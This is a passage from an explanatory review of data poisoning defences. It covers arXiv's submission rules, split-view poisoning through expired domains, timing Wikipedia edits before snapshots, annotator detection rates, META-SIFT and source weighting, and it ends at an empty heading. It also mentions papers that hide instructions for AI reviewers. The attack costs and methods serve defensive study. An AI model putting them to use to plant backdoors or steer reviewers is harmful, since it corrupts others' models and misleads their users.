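arXiv changed its rules several times in 2025 and 2026, mostly because language models had made papers cheap to produce. In late 2025 it began to require that computer-science review articles and position papers pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder explained that arXiv lacked the resources for in-depth checks of its own. On 21 January 2026 it stopped accepting an institutional email address as sufficient grounds for a first submission. Under the rules in *Math Endorsement*, for instance, mathematicians may get automatic endorsement if they have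 such an address and have also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence, such as references to nonexistent papers, that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media quoted him as writing that when authors do this, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce it at scale.

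On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice the 20,569 of September 2024, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Unless the number of volunteer moderators has grown as much, each paper now gets less attention than it did two years ago. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations could get round it by having different co-authors submit.

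These rules make it harder to flood arXiv, but they do little to stop someone who wants to post only a few papers. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of a collection of image-caption pairs. The same share of September's submissions is about four papers, which two people could post in a month without exceeding the limit. The comparison is rough, since one paper can supply many training examples or none. But to supply 1% of submissions, an attacker would need about 400 papers and 200 submitters, and moderators would be much more likely to notice.

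### Accountability

Somebody who has passed an endorsement check may still be dishonest, but the best argument for the check is that it gives contributors something to lose. A scientist who planted poisoned figures in a paper would risk a ban, and perhaps a career, for a very uncertain effect on someone else's model. An anonymous user risks almost nothing, because they can open another account the next day.

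This deterrent works only if the name on the paper is the right one. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that people with no connection to a scientific collaboration had sometimes submitted papers in its name without telling it, and that members had sometimes submitted papers their collaboration had not cleared. If someone adds an author without permission, arXiv would generally refer them to their academic institution, but that is little threat to an attacker who doesn't have one.

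Some people with reputations to protect still risk them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes published papers that contain instructions for AI reviewers. Presumably the authors put them there to influence those reviewers, and the journals' editors and human reviewers failed to remove them. The instructions target models that review the paper, not models that later train on it, but someone could get text meant for training data past the same editors.

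The Croatian technology magazine Bug mentions a case closer to data poisoning, in which scientists deliberately published false information and later found it in AI-generated answers. The case only suggests that models trained on the false information, because a chatbot can also pick up a claim from a live web search.

A restricted source also has the disadvantage of being small, so a fixed number of poisoned images makes up a larger share of it. An attacker who places 100 poisoned images in a web scrape of a million has poisoned 0.01% of it. The same 100 images make up 1% of an archive of 10,000, and a trusted set of 1,000 images drawn at random from that archive would contain about ten of them. The archive's posting rules would have to keep out 99 of the attacker's 100 images to match the scrape's poisoning rate. An attacker who knows that developers trust the archive has good reason to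 target it.

### Error rates in edited journals

Contributors can be honest and still post things that are false. Biomedical journals restrict publication more than most large sources do, yet some of their papers cite publications that do not exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million papers indexed in PubMed for such references. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025, the rate was one in 458. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives a rate of one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026.

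Over the whole period the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that they checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier and left out the other 23%, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the precision of the automated check as 91%, which means about one in eleven of the references it flagged may have been genuine.

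The error rate also depends on what a developer counts as one example. About one paper in 880 contained a fabricated reference, but only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. By this measure alone, a trusted set of whole papers would be 99.89% pure, while a set of individual references would be 99.996% pure.

Both figures are high, but they cover only one type of mistake. It is easy to catch, since a program can look up a reference in seconds, yet reviewers and editors missed thousands. Retraction Watch has reported fake references in an editorial whose co-authors included the editors of a higher-education journal. The audit is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because fake references may come from careless use of a language model, and an attacker who wants to avoid attention would cite real papers.

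### Accurate posts with the wrong labels

Even honest experts write captions for readers, not to train classifiers. An encyclopedia might caption a photograph of a president walking a dog with the president's name and the date. The caption is accurate, but a developer who needs pictures labelled "dog" cannot use it without changing the text. The caption "Results of the second run" in a physics paper is probably also correct, but it would fit thousands of different graphs.

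The developer can avoid this problem by choosing a source whose contributors already do the labelling task. If specialists at a natural history museum record the species of every specimen, their catalogue provides excellent labels for a species classifier. But this solution is narrow, because the museum's beetles are pinned on white card and the catalogue has poor coverage of beetles on leaves.

Another option is to take only the images from the restricted source and pay someone to label them. Someone still has to check the new labels, but they don't depend on the people who posted the images. The posting rules then serve only as evidence that nobody has altered the images.

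### Buying an old address

All these restrictions govern what people put on a platform, but Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can change what a developer downloads without posting anything on the original site.

Each image address in a collection such as LAION's belongs to a web domain, which its owner must renew. If the owner lets the domain lapse, anyone can buy it and decide what appears at every address on it. The dataset still lists the old addresses with the old captions, so everyone who downloads the images afterwards gets the new owner's images. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it see different content.

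"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates how much of a dataset somebody could take over. It reports lookups of the dataset's domains from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counts a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. It then identifies which expired domains were for sale and calculates how many images an attacker could control for a given budget, starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar.

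| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
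| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

For $60 a year, someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in the case of LAION-400M. Older datasets tend to have more lapsed domains, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the data had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains collected early on had expired by then.

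The attack matters only if people still download the images, so Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted a download when one internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. In six months they found more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

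An attacker who owns an image's address cannot edit its caption, which is part of the published list, but can buy domains whose images already have useful captions. To test this, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model put a chosen photograph in the wrong class 60% of the time. In a second test, it made an image-safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both tests targeted single images, which requires far fewer poisoned images than a backdoor.

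They also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, which its new owner was using to show advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. Changed images alone would not have identified an attack, because by April 2022, a few months after LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its 408 million images had changed at least slightly.

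No posting restriction can prevent this attack, because the attacker never posts on the restricted site. Suppose a museum allows only its curators to publish photographs, then moves to a new web address and lets the old one lapse. Its rules controlled what appeared at the old address when the dataset's compilers visited, but they do not apply to whoever owns that address now.

### Checking that a file is the same

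To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset compilers publish a cryptographic hash of every image. The downloader computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash differs from the published one. An attacker cannot feasibly make a different image with the same hash. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted the idea after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the most popular download program gained an option to check the hashes. Three large collections released after the first version of their paper, MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, still had no hashes.

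The check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files from 2018. A developer who required a match would have lost two thirds of the dataset, most of it to harmless changes. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would save many of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

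As with SpecGuard's draft model, a matching hash does not show that the file was clean to begin with, so an already poisoned image would pass. The developer must also trust the maintainer who publishes the hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of what maintainers distribute, so that a dishonest or hacked maintainer could not secretly give different data to different people.

### Editing just before a snapshot

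The second attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, exploits the delay between a bad edit and its correction. Wikipedia bars crawlers from scraping the live site and offers regular snapshots instead. Of the bad edits that editors catch, they undo about half within five minutes, though slow cases raise the average to 2.5 hours. An edit made at a random moment would probably be gone before the next snapshot. But the snapshots followed a public timetable and the software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could usually estimate to within about half an hour when the software would copy a particular article.

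The attacker has to make the edit late enough that editors don't reverse it before the snapshot, but early enough to be included. Carlini and colleagues combined their errors in predicting the snapshot time with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reversed changes. They estimated that, with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. The text then remains in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later.

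They made no edits to test this. They expect blocks and rate limits to prevent anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia, but an attacker with a narrower aim would need to poison much less of it. Someone who tried one edit on each of 100 chosen articles could expect six or seven to get through, and could try again on the rest at the next snapshot.

Posting restrictions help against this attack because a new account cannot edit a page under extended confirmed protection, even in the minutes before a snapshot. However, Wikipedia's policy advises against using that level as a first resort in most cases, and an encyclopedia that protected every article would lose the contributors who write it.

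Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the snapshots instead. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that a bad edit lasting 2.5 hours would have only about a one-in-ten chance of being live when the software copied the article. The second is to copy each article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make during that time. Waiting a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from about 50% to 90%.

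Both defences rely on somebody recognising a bad edit. Poison can be harder to recognise than vandalism, which is usually obvious, because it can consist of small, plausible changes that are spread over months and affect only how a model learns. Both defences are also weaker for articles that few people watch. An attacker could use several accounts to restore an edit each time a moderator removed it, which would reduce the benefit of a random order.

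### Approved lists and agreement between sites

A developer can also restrict sources directly by downloading only from a list of approved domains. Each approval needs a date, because a domain that deserved approval in 2021 may have a new owner by 2026. Carlini and colleagues checked registration records to look for past attacks, and a developer could do the same before each download and drop any domain that had changed hands. This would also remove the sites of businesses that had been sold and sites that had let a registration lapse by accident.

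Someone still has to decide which domains belong on the list. Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION built its collections, has no original clean copy to compare against and no editor who reviews changes. Carlini and colleagues conclude that any choice of trusted domains there is "ad-hoc at best". A developer who already has some trusted examples could use them to measure which sources help a model, but that would not show where to get the first ones.

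They also suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of websites and the developer requires the pair to appear on three sites chosen at random. The probability that the attacker controls all three is 0.01³, or one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the three sites are independent, and on the web they often are not. Hundreds of sites may copy a news agency's photograph along with its mistaken caption. An attacker could also buy many lapsed domains cheaply, and thirty of them would look like thirty separate sites unless the developer traced who owned them. Carlini and colleagues compare the difficulty to reaching consensus in a blockchain, where one participant must not gain extra influence by appearing as many. They leave a working method for future research.

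Requiring agreement also removes anything that exists in only one place, such as a farmer's photograph of a rare crop disease posted once on a local forum. Common images, such as a company logo or a picture of the Eiffel Tower, would easily pass.

### What restriction leaves out

Every stricter rule removes some good data along with the bad. The hash check removes images that website owners have only resized, and arXiv's rule on review articles and position papers removes some useful ones that nobody has yet reviewed. A developer who needs only a few hundred trusted examples can tolerate a large loss if it is spread evenly across the data, but these rules remove some kinds of data more than others.

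Moderators can hardly judge a paper they cannot read, and arXiv now requires authors who submit in another language to include an English translation. According to Physics Today, non-English papers make up only about 1% of submissions, though one of them, a French paper on algebraic geometry from 2005, has 1,212 citations.

Endorsement excludes people in a similar way. *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher who complained that arXiv's endorsement requirement disadvantages newcomers without academic connections. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. This is one side's account of a single case. Still, people who need an established author's support will find it easier to get if they work or study at a university.

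Content filters can narrow the range of viewpoints too. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that automatic filters are likely to erase the experiences of marginalised groups unless someone carefully examines the context. A list of approved domains could easily do the same if it included only large institutions.

Multilingual datasets often rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do, and some of its other language editions are easier to poison. Carlini and colleagues repeated their snapshot analysis for 35 of these editions. In 22, malicious edits were more likely to reach a snapshot than in English, and the estimated likelihood ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across the 35. Developers who work in smaller languages have a harder choice, because leaving out an exposed edition might remove much of the available text in that language. A trusted set without that language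 would also not help find a backdoor that appears only when someone uses the language.

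## How clean a trusted set must be, and who can check it

A trusted set from a restricted source may still contain a few poisoned examples, so a developer needs to know how much harm those examples can do. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested this by running each of five defences with a clean trusted set, and again with a set that included some poisoned or mislabelled examples.

| Defence | Trusted set | What the score measures | Guessing or no defence | Clean set | Bad examples | Contaminated set |
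|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 handwritten digits | AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 traffic signs | Attack success rate | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 traffic signs | Attack success rate | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| MW-Net | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Clean accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

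AUC is the probability that MNTD rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Higher is better for every measure except attack success rate, where lower is better.

The abstract of *META-SIFT* describes these results as performance dropping dramatically with less than 1% poison, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim for all five defences. Only the I-BAU result fits it. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse had 3% poison in its set, and MW-Net still helped when a fifth of its labels were wrong.

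### Why some defences tolerate more poison

The frequency detector learns from trusted images what the frequency spectrum of an unaltered image looks like. A single image with the trigger was probably enough to make that trigger look normal. But the exact figure of 3.11% may not be reliable, because in another test Zeng and colleagues gave the detector 100 images drawn at random from data with 5% poison (so about five were likely poisoned), and it still caught 44.88% of the poisoned images.

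MNTD uses the trusted images to train 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the trusted images contain poison, the models meant to be clean may be backdoored too, which would leave less difference for the classifier to detect.

I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both paste suspected triggers onto some of the trusted images and train the model to label those images correctly. Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU does this to fewer images, so a handful of poisoned images in the trusted set can more easily counteract the training by teaching the model to mislabel images that contain the trigger.

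MW-Net uses the trusted set to decide how much each training example should count. When 20 of the trusted labels were wrong, the same share as in the training data, MW-Net kept more than half of its accuracy gain over training without a defence. The wrong labels were random, so their effects probably partly cancelled out. Twenty labels with the same mistake might have done more damage.

The percentage of poison in the whole set can also be misleading. *GARD* (2026) presents a defence for models like CLIP that uses 20,000 trusted images, 20 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When all the images were clean, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 0.82%. Adding one image with the trigger and the attacker's label to the set raised the rate to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. Two images are 0.01% of the set but 9% of the target class. The model's clean accuracy stayed at about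 60–61%, so the developer could not have detected the problem from it.

Some defences are less fragile. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that compares incoming images with a trusted set. Its AUC was 0.984 with a clean set, 0.979 when 1% of the set carried the same trigger as the attack, and 0.931 at 5%. Poisoning 1% of the set with a different trigger made no difference. The detector relies on clean inputs correlating more strongly with trusted ones than backdoored inputs do, and a few bad examples seem to weaken that difference only slightly. The test covered only one attack on CIFAR-10, and the AUC of one variant of the detector fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878 at 5%.

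### What annotators miss

The obvious way to keep poison out of a trusted set is to have people inspect it. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. For each of 16 attacks, they built a dataset of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. Three different annotators inspected each dataset. A web page displayed each image with its label, and the annotator decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

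The annotators also rejected 9.13% of the clean images by mistake. If they did so equally often for every kind of attack, the amount of poison among the images they approved follows from their miss rates:

| What the attack changes | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed | Poison before inspection | Poison after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% | 10% | 1.3% |
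| Image only | 5 | over 86% | 10% | about 9.5% |

Inspection removed most of the wrong labels but hardly helped against attacks that changed only the image. Annotators flagged at most 14% of those poisoned images and 9.13% of the clean ones, which is little better than flagging at random. Even for the attacks they spotted well, about 1% poison remained, roughly the level that disabled I-BAU and MNTD.

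Adding annotators would help catch changed labels. If two people made independent mistakes and the developer kept only images that both approved, about 1.2% of the images with changed labels and triggers would get through, compared with 74% for attacks that change only the image. It would take 31 annotators to bring the second figure below 1%, and together they would reject about 95% of the clean images. Real annotators would do worse because they tend to miss the same difficult images.

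The study is limited to CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 × 32 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution to future work. A pasted square is easier to see in a sharp photograph, but a large photograph also has more room to hide a faint pattern. The label-only figure comes from three people looking at one dataset. Three of the five image-only attacks are versions of Narcissus, which adds a faint pattern to images of the target class and keeps their labels.

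The annotators also judged images one at a time. Someone who compared many images from the same class, or used software to amplify faint patterns, might catch more poisoned images. But one image in ten was poisoned here, and people who expect one in ten thousand may pay less attention.

### Sifting a clean subset out of poisoned data

Since most defences need only a small trusted set, software can look for a few hundred examples that are almost certainly clean instead of trying to find every poisoned one. Zeng and colleagues first tried this with five existing outlier detectors, choosing the 100 least suspicious CIFAR-10 images in each class. Across four attacks, no detector chose a set in which more than 94% of the target-class images were clean, and several did worse than random selection.

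One of the five methods trains a model on all the data, uses the model to reconstruct a typical image of each class, and keeps the images closest to that reconstruction. Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 images it chose from the target class were poisoned, presumably because the model had learned the attacker's pattern as the most typical feature of the class.

META-SIFT, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose instead, assumes that poisoning shifts the distribution of the data, so a model trained only on clean examples should make large errors on poisoned ones. For example, a model trained on clean traffic signs will predict "stop" for a stop sign with a yellow square, so its loss will be high if the recorded label is "speed limit".

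The method therefore looks for a way to split the dataset D into a part B, used for training, and a remainder on which the trained model does as badly as possible:

maximise over B: the sum of L(θ*(B), z) over all examples z outside B,

where θ*(B) minimises the sum of L(θ, z) over all examples z in B.

Here L is the loss and θ are the model's parameters. B must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data, where ε is an upper limit on the fraction that is poisoned. Zeng and colleagues set ε to 0.5, which assumes that most of the data are clean.

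Solving this exactly would mean training a model for every possible split. META-SIFT instead gives each example i a weight v_i between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly it belongs to the training part:

maximise over v: the sum of (1 − v_i) · L(θ*(v), z_i),

where θ*(v) minimises the sum of v_i · L(θ, z_i).

Small changes in the weights now cause small changes in the result, so the computer can improve the weights step by step. For CIFAR-10, it would still have to adjust 50,000 of them. META-SIFT therefore trains a small network of 100 nodes that takes an example's loss as input and outputs that example's weight.

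The procedure has these steps:

1. Train the model on all the data for one pass, with every weight at 1.
2. Take a batch of examples and try a training step with the current weights.
3. Adjust the weight network according to how that step changed the losses.
4. Repeat the training step with the new weights, then go on to the next batch until all the data have been used once.
5. Run the whole procedure several times (five on CIFAR-10) with different random seeds.
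6. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, and average the weights that the different runs give each one.
7. Keep the highest-weighted examples in each class.

The weighted version drops the formal requirements on the size and balance of B. Starting with all weights at 1 and stopping early keeps most examples in the training part. Choosing the same number of examples from each class at the end keeps the trusted set balanced.

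META-SIFT took about eight minutes on CIFAR-10 on the researchers' hardware. Three of the older methods need a trained model, and training it alone took about 90 minutes. Under all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, META-SIFT chose 1,000 images without including a poisoned one. It also avoided every poisoned image in all the settings tested on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Defences worked about as well with these sets as with data known to be clean. After I-BAU, the attack success rate was 10.65% with a sifted set, 12.58% with randomly chosen clean images, and 96.55% with images drawn at random from the poisoned data.

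Larger selections are less reliable. On traffic signs, META-SIFT could choose around 4,000 clean images (10% of the data) when the attacker only changed labels, but under the Narcissus attack its precision held up only to about 2,000. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it can reliably select about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for most defences but too little to train a good model. In one test on CIFAR-10, META-SIFT could choose 5,170 images before including a poisoned one, but only 280 without the random changes to the images.

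The method also needs most examples in each class to be clean. It still chose sets with no poison when 40% of the target class was poisoned. At 50% it failed, and its sets contained between about a quarter and two thirds as much poison as randomly selected sets would have.

META-SIFT may also leave out unusual clean examples, such as a sign photographed at night, because they too can have a high loss. The trusted set could then cover unusual inputs poorly. Zeng and colleagues suggest, however, that the sifted sets slightly outperformed random clean ones because their images were more consistent, which helped the defences reconstruct triggers.

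### Attacks on META-SIFT and later tests

Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, META-SIFT, by adding noise that made poisoned images look harmless. One kind of noise reduced the poisoned images' average loss on a clean model from 5.135 to 0.0015. The other made an already trained copy of META-SIFT give them high weights. When rerun on the altered data, META-SIFT still selected 1,000 clean images in every test.

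This is only partly reassuring, because the noise sometimes ruined the attack it was meant to hide. Narcissus's attack success rate fell from 100% to less than 10% when Zeng and colleagues added the noise. Only BadNets, the attack in the stop-sign example, remained strong, at 89% and 92%. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether somebody could design a practical attack that gets past META-SIFT.

*Q-Detection* (2025) still calls META-SIFT the state of the art, although it lists the amount of computation the method needs as a drawback. Independent tests have been less favourable. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested META-SIFT, set to choose 1% of each class, for developers who take a pretrained image model and train only a few layers on top. In one traffic-sign test, where the Blended attack had poisoned 25% of the target class, 16 of the 30 images META-SIFT chose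 from that class were poisoned, compared with the seven or eight expected from random selection.

Zhang and colleagues found that training only the last layers makes clean and poisoned images harder to tell apart, which may explain why META-SIFT did badly. Their own method keeps an image only if it belongs to the largest cluster of its class in several layers of the network and has the same neighbours in each. It chose completely clean sets in 212 of 225 tests. Like META-SIFT, it assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in every class. The evidence for it so far comes from its developers.

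In 2026, Han and colleagues tested META-SIFT by using its ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images of CIFAR-10 to see how many of 500 poisoned ones they would remove. The poisoned images had correct labels and no trigger, and were meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image. In the best setting, this removed 105 of them on average, and in the worst 24. Discarding 1,000 images at random would have removed about ten. On Tiny ImageNet, META-SIFT removed 3.3 of 250 poisoned images, barely more than the 2.5 expected by chance.

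These results show that META-SIFT is a poor filter for this kind of poison, but not that its trusted sets are contaminated, since a poisoned image can stay out of the bottom 1,000 without reaching the top 1,000. Zhang and colleagues examined the images that META-SIFT actually chose, so their results are more worrying. Many of the failures they found involved attacks that change labels, which annotators usually notice, so people who inspect a sifted set could catch many of its mistakes.

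### Drawing a trusted set at random

A developer could also draw examples at random from the untrusted data and rely on poison being rare. If a fraction q of the data is poisoned, n random examples are all clean with probability (1 − q)^n. For 1,000 examples, this probability is about 90% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 37% at 0.1% and 0.004% at 1%.

The annotators' error rates show how much inspection would improve these chances. Suppose the developer has them inspect random images until they have approved 1,000, which takes about 1,100 images. If they make mistakes as often as in the study, the probability that the approved set contains no poison is:

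| Poison in the untrusted data | No inspection | Inspection, label-only attack | Inspection, label and image changed | Inspection, image-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 91% | 89% | 39% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 40% | 30% | 0.007% |

When the attacker changes only the image, random sampling therefore justifies trust almost as well as inspection does. When the attacker also changes labels, inspection makes a large difference at 0.1% and still helps at 0.01%, but at 1% neither method is likely to produce a clean set.

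The size of the set matters as much as the poisoning rate. A defence that needs 100 images has a 90% chance of getting a clean set when the poisoning rate is 0.1%. A defence that needs 1,000 images has the same chance only when the rate is 0.01%. At that lower rate, the 20,000 images that *GARD* uses have only about a 14% chance of all being clean. On average, two of them would be poisoned, and two poisoned images were enough to raise the attack success rate to 68.68% when both belonged to the target class.

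Some defences can work without a perfectly clean set. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random set of 1,000 images will contain at least eight poisoned ones, the number that disabled I-BAU, almost 80% of the time. If 0.1% is poisoned, this happens about once in 100,000 draws. The experiment does not show how much one or two poisoned images would damage I-BAU, so a developer would have to test this before relying on a nearly clean set.

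A random sample is harder for an attacker to target than a trusted archive or a team of inspectors. An attacker can poison an archive that developers are known to trust, or design poison that inspectors overlook. If the developer draws the sample secretly after collecting the data, the attacker can raise the chance that it contains poison only by poisoning more of the data. A random sample also resembles the data it comes from, so it has better coverage than most restricted sources, although a small one will miss rare cases.

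The developer does not know the poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues, for instance, assume a defender who cannot even tell whether the data is poisoned. Inspecting a sample can only put an upper limit on the rate. Suppose annotators inspect 1,000 random images, and experts then establish that every image the annotators flagged is clean. The developer could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.34% of the data has both a trigger and a changed label. For attacks that change only the image, the limit would be 2.1%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, annotators would have to inspect about 34,000 images for attacks that also change the label and 214,000 for image-only attacks.

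A developer may get a better estimate of how much of a dataset is poisoned from what an attack would cost. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M would cost $60 a year. If an attacker poisoned that share, a random sample of 1,000 images would have about a 90% chance of being entirely clean. If the attacker had bought all the expired domains and poisoned the 0.71% of images they hosted, the chance would have been less than 0.1%.

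Random sampling doesn't remove honest labeling mistakes, even if the sample contains no poison. If 5% of the labels in a scraped dataset are wrong, a random set of 1,000 examples will have about 50 wrong labels. Annotators who miss 8.33% of those errors would leave about four in the set. A developer who draws the set at random should therefore still have people check the labels.

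## Weighing sources and examples against a small trusted set

A developer who has a reasonably clean trusted set can use it during training to decide how much the model should learn from the rest of the data. If this works, the finished model needs no repair. The developer also doesn't have to accept or reject each source outright. A photo forum with some wrong labels can still contribute, but its pictures count for less than those from a carefully labeled archive. Some methods weight whole sources, while others correct or weight individual examples.

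### Comparing a source with the trusted set

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, weight whole sources. They assume a trusted set drawn at random from the target distribution, meaning the inputs on which the model has to work, and N untrusted sources that may each have a different distribution. They measure how far source i is from the target by its discrepancy:

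dᵢ = the largest value of |Lᵢ(h) − L_T(h)| over all predictors h

Here Lᵢ(h) is the expected loss of h on the source, L_T(h) is its expected loss on the target distribution, and h can be any predictor of the kind the developer plans to train, such as a linear classifier. If a source labels every stop sign as a speed limit sign, the discrepancy is large, because a classifier that does well on the trusted set will do badly on the source. The discrepancy is small when the source's pictures and labels are similar to those in the trusted set, since every classifier then does about equally well on both.

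For a task with two classes, the developer can estimate the discrepancy by training one extra classifier. The developer flips all the source's labels, adds the trusted set, and trains the classifier to fit both parts. The estimate is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two parts. If the source resembles the trusted set, the flipped labels contradict the trusted ones, so the error rates add up to about 1 and the discrepancy is near 0. If all the source's labels are wrong, flipping them makes them correct, so one classifier can fit both parts and the discrepancy is near 1.

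If the trusted set has only daylight pictures, correctly labelled night photographs will also get less weight, so a large discrepancy is not evidence of an attack.

### Choosing the weights

Each source gets a weight wᵢ of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The developer trains the predictor that minimises the weighted average of its losses on the sources. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this predictor's expected loss on the target distribution is at most:

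L* + 4 · Σ wᵢRᵢ + 2 · Σ wᵢdᵢ + 6M · √(ln(4/δ)/2) · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

- L* is the loss of the best available predictor, which no choice of weights can improve.
- Rᵢ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available predictors could fit random labels on source i. It is high when overfitting is easy.
- Σ wᵢdᵢ is the average discrepancy, the price of learning from sources that differ from the target.
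- The last term is the price of having few examples. M is the largest possible loss and mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The term grows if a small source gets a large weight.

The developer would like to choose the weights that make this bound as low as possible. Konstantinov and Lampert leave out the complexity term because they expect it to be similar for all sources. (This is less convincing when the sources differ greatly in size, since complexity usually falls as the number of examples grows.) They replace the true discrepancies with estimates and minimise:

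Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

The number λ, chosen by cross-validation on the trusted set, sets the balance between similarity and quantity. The solution to the minimisation gives no weight to any source whose discrepancy dᵢ is above a cutoff c. Any other source gets a weight proportional to mᵢ(c − dᵢ), its size times its distance below the cutoff. The cutoff is the value at which the sum of mᵢ(c − dᵢ)², over the sources below it, equals λ².

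Suppose a developer has 1,000 trusted photographs and three untrusted sources. The developer also trains on the trusted set, treating it as a fourth source with a discrepancy of 0.

| Source | Examples | Discrepancy | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 50 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 15.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Museum archive | 5,000 | 0.04 | 0% | 43.8% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Photo forum | 20,000 | 0.08 | 0% | 40.7% | 20.6% | 3.8% |
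| Web scrape | 500,000 | 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 72.1% | 95.1% |

When λ is small, the developer gives weight only to the trusted set. When λ is very large, every example counts the same, which amounts to merging all the data and ignoring the discrepancies. At λ = 5 the cutoff is 0.092, so the scrape gets no weight despite its size, and a forum photograph counts about an eighth as much as a trusted one. The last term of the bound is then as small as it would be with about 14,000 equally weighted examples instead of 1,000. For losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the constants in the bound would correspond to a λ of about 4.4.

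The method also works when a source, such as a hospital, cannot hand over its data. The developer can send the trusted set to each source, which then computes its own discrepancy. Since a dishonest source could report a false figure, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the calculation in secure hardware. Sharing the trusted set also lets a potential attacker study it.

### Tests on reviews and animal photographs

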